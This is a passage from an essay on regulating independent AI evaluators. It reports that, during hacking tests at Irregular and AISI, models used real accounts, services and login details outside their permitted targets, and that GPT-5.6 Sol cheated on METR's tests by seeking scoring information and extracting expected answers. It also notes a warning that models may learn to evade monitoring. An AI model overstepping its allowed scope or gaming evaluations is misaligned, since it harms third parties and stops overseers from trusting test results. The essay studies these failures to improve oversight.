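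Strict accreditation could exclude small groups that find problems the established evaluators miss, and there are too few evaluators already. A regulator could limit this risk by requiring accreditation only for official audits and continuing to accept reports from anyone. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo, Transluce and other organizations that could get more work from a formal auditing system, though their jobs also give them relevant experience.

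### Tests that reached real systems

Independence is of little use if the evaluator can't control the models it tests. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta with their safeguards off got onto the internet during hacking tests at the evaluator Irregular and broke into real organizations' systems.

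Two mistakes together caused the main incident. Irregular had given the models a fictional target company whose name also belonged to a real website, and the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. According to OpenAI (2026), its models had been told that they had no internet access, and one attacked the real site as though it were part of the exercise. The model also found and used login details for the site.

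Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the problem mostly to internet controls and human oversight. The company says it runs thousands of simulations before a typical release, usually within 48 to 72 hours. The incidents were hard to spot because they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps. Ordinary security software was little help because hacking tests constantly produce suspicious activity. Irregular stopped the test, notified the affected parties, and promised more manual review and a paper on safer methods.

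Irregular said that the models had not made a sophisticated escape. This is a fair point about the models, but it makes the failure harder to excuse. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Semafor that preventing internet access during such tests is a matter of "basic control measures". The reported rate of "fewer than one in 10,000" also offers limited reassurance, because Irregular does not say how many incidents or simulations there were. That rate is compatible with up to nine incidents in 100,000 simulations.

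The company waited to publish its account until its customers had made their own statements, and said it did so out of respect for their processes. Developers that hire a testing firm will probably expect this. But the owners of the real systems, and other evaluators with similar set-ups, needed the information more urgently. A regulator could require testers to report any contact with real systems within a day or two, regardless of their contracts.

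### The incident at AISI

AISI had a similar problem at about the same time and gave a fuller account. It had deliberately connected its models to the internet so they could download tools, as a real attacker would. The instructions named the simulated networks the models were allowed to attack, but in some cases the models also used real accounts and services outside those networks.

According to OpenAI's summary of AISI's findings, the evaluation began on July 25, and AISI noticed unusual data transfers on July 28. It stopped the related tests and contained the activity within roughly an hour. AISI identified 19 events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another company's models. It acknowledged that it had not explicitly told the models how they could use the open internet, which may have contributed to the events.

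These details let outsiders judge the response. Stopping the activity within an hour was fast, but the models had been running for up to three days before anyone noticed. AISI told OpenAI on August 3, six days after detecting the problem. Irregular's account has no comparable timeline or count of events, so outsiders can't judge its monitoring in the same way. AISI may have found it easier to be open because it has no paying customers to protect, though a government institute can also lose its budget after an embarrassment.

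Evaluators are also attractive targets for attackers, because they have access to advanced models and companies' secrets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed its public systems for weaknesses. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A break-in could do more damage as evaluators get deeper access, so a regulator should examine an evaluator's security before giving it a model that lacks safeguards.

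Safer tests can also be less informative. After the incidents, Irregular cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them, a person familiar with the matter told Semafor. This protects outsiders, but a test without internet access may underestimate what an attacker could do. Evaluators could build a closed copy of the useful parts of the internet, or route every outside connection through a filter that allows only a short list of sites. They would also need staff who can stop a test at any hour.

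Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for good-faith testing, but only for auditors who follow established best practices. Without protection, an evaluator that fears a lawsuit over every accident may refuse the most valuable work. The condition is important after these incidents because an evaluator with complete immunity would have less reason to check whether a company it invented for a test really exists.

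### When the model cheats on the test

Competent evaluators also have to recognize when a measurement has failed. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it estimated the model's "time horizon", the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. To measure task length, METR times skilled people on a range of software tasks. A model with a time horizon of two hours has an even chance of finishing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

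GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's tests. In some tasks it looked for hidden information about how METR would score its work, and in one it extracted code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR's estimate therefore depended almost entirely on how it counted those attempts.

| How METR treated cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
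|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

None of the three methods of scoring cheating is obviously right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can make the model look too weak, because it might have been able to do the task honestly, while counting it as a success can make the model look far too strong. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval was 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

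METR said that none of these numbers was a robust measurement. A less careful evaluator could have published 11.3 hours, the result of its normal method, and left readers with a precise but unreliable figure. A developer could have advertised 270 hours. Requiring a single score from each test would encourage this kind of error, so regulators should ask evaluators to report how they handled cheating and what the result would have been had they handled it differently.

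METR still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing systems and could not fully automate AI research. That may well be correct, but METR relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, as well as on the long-term trend in AI abilities. When an independent test fails, the evaluator may have to depend on the developer's results again, and the regulator should treat any part of the conclusion based on those results as the developer's claim.

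METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly, since OpenAI had noticed the problems and shared them. But it warned that a future model with fewer visible faults could be more worrying if it had learned to hide them. METR wrote that a traditional test before release can't distinguish a well-behaved model from one that has learned to evade monitoring. To investigate this, evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems, including records of the model's behavior throughout training.
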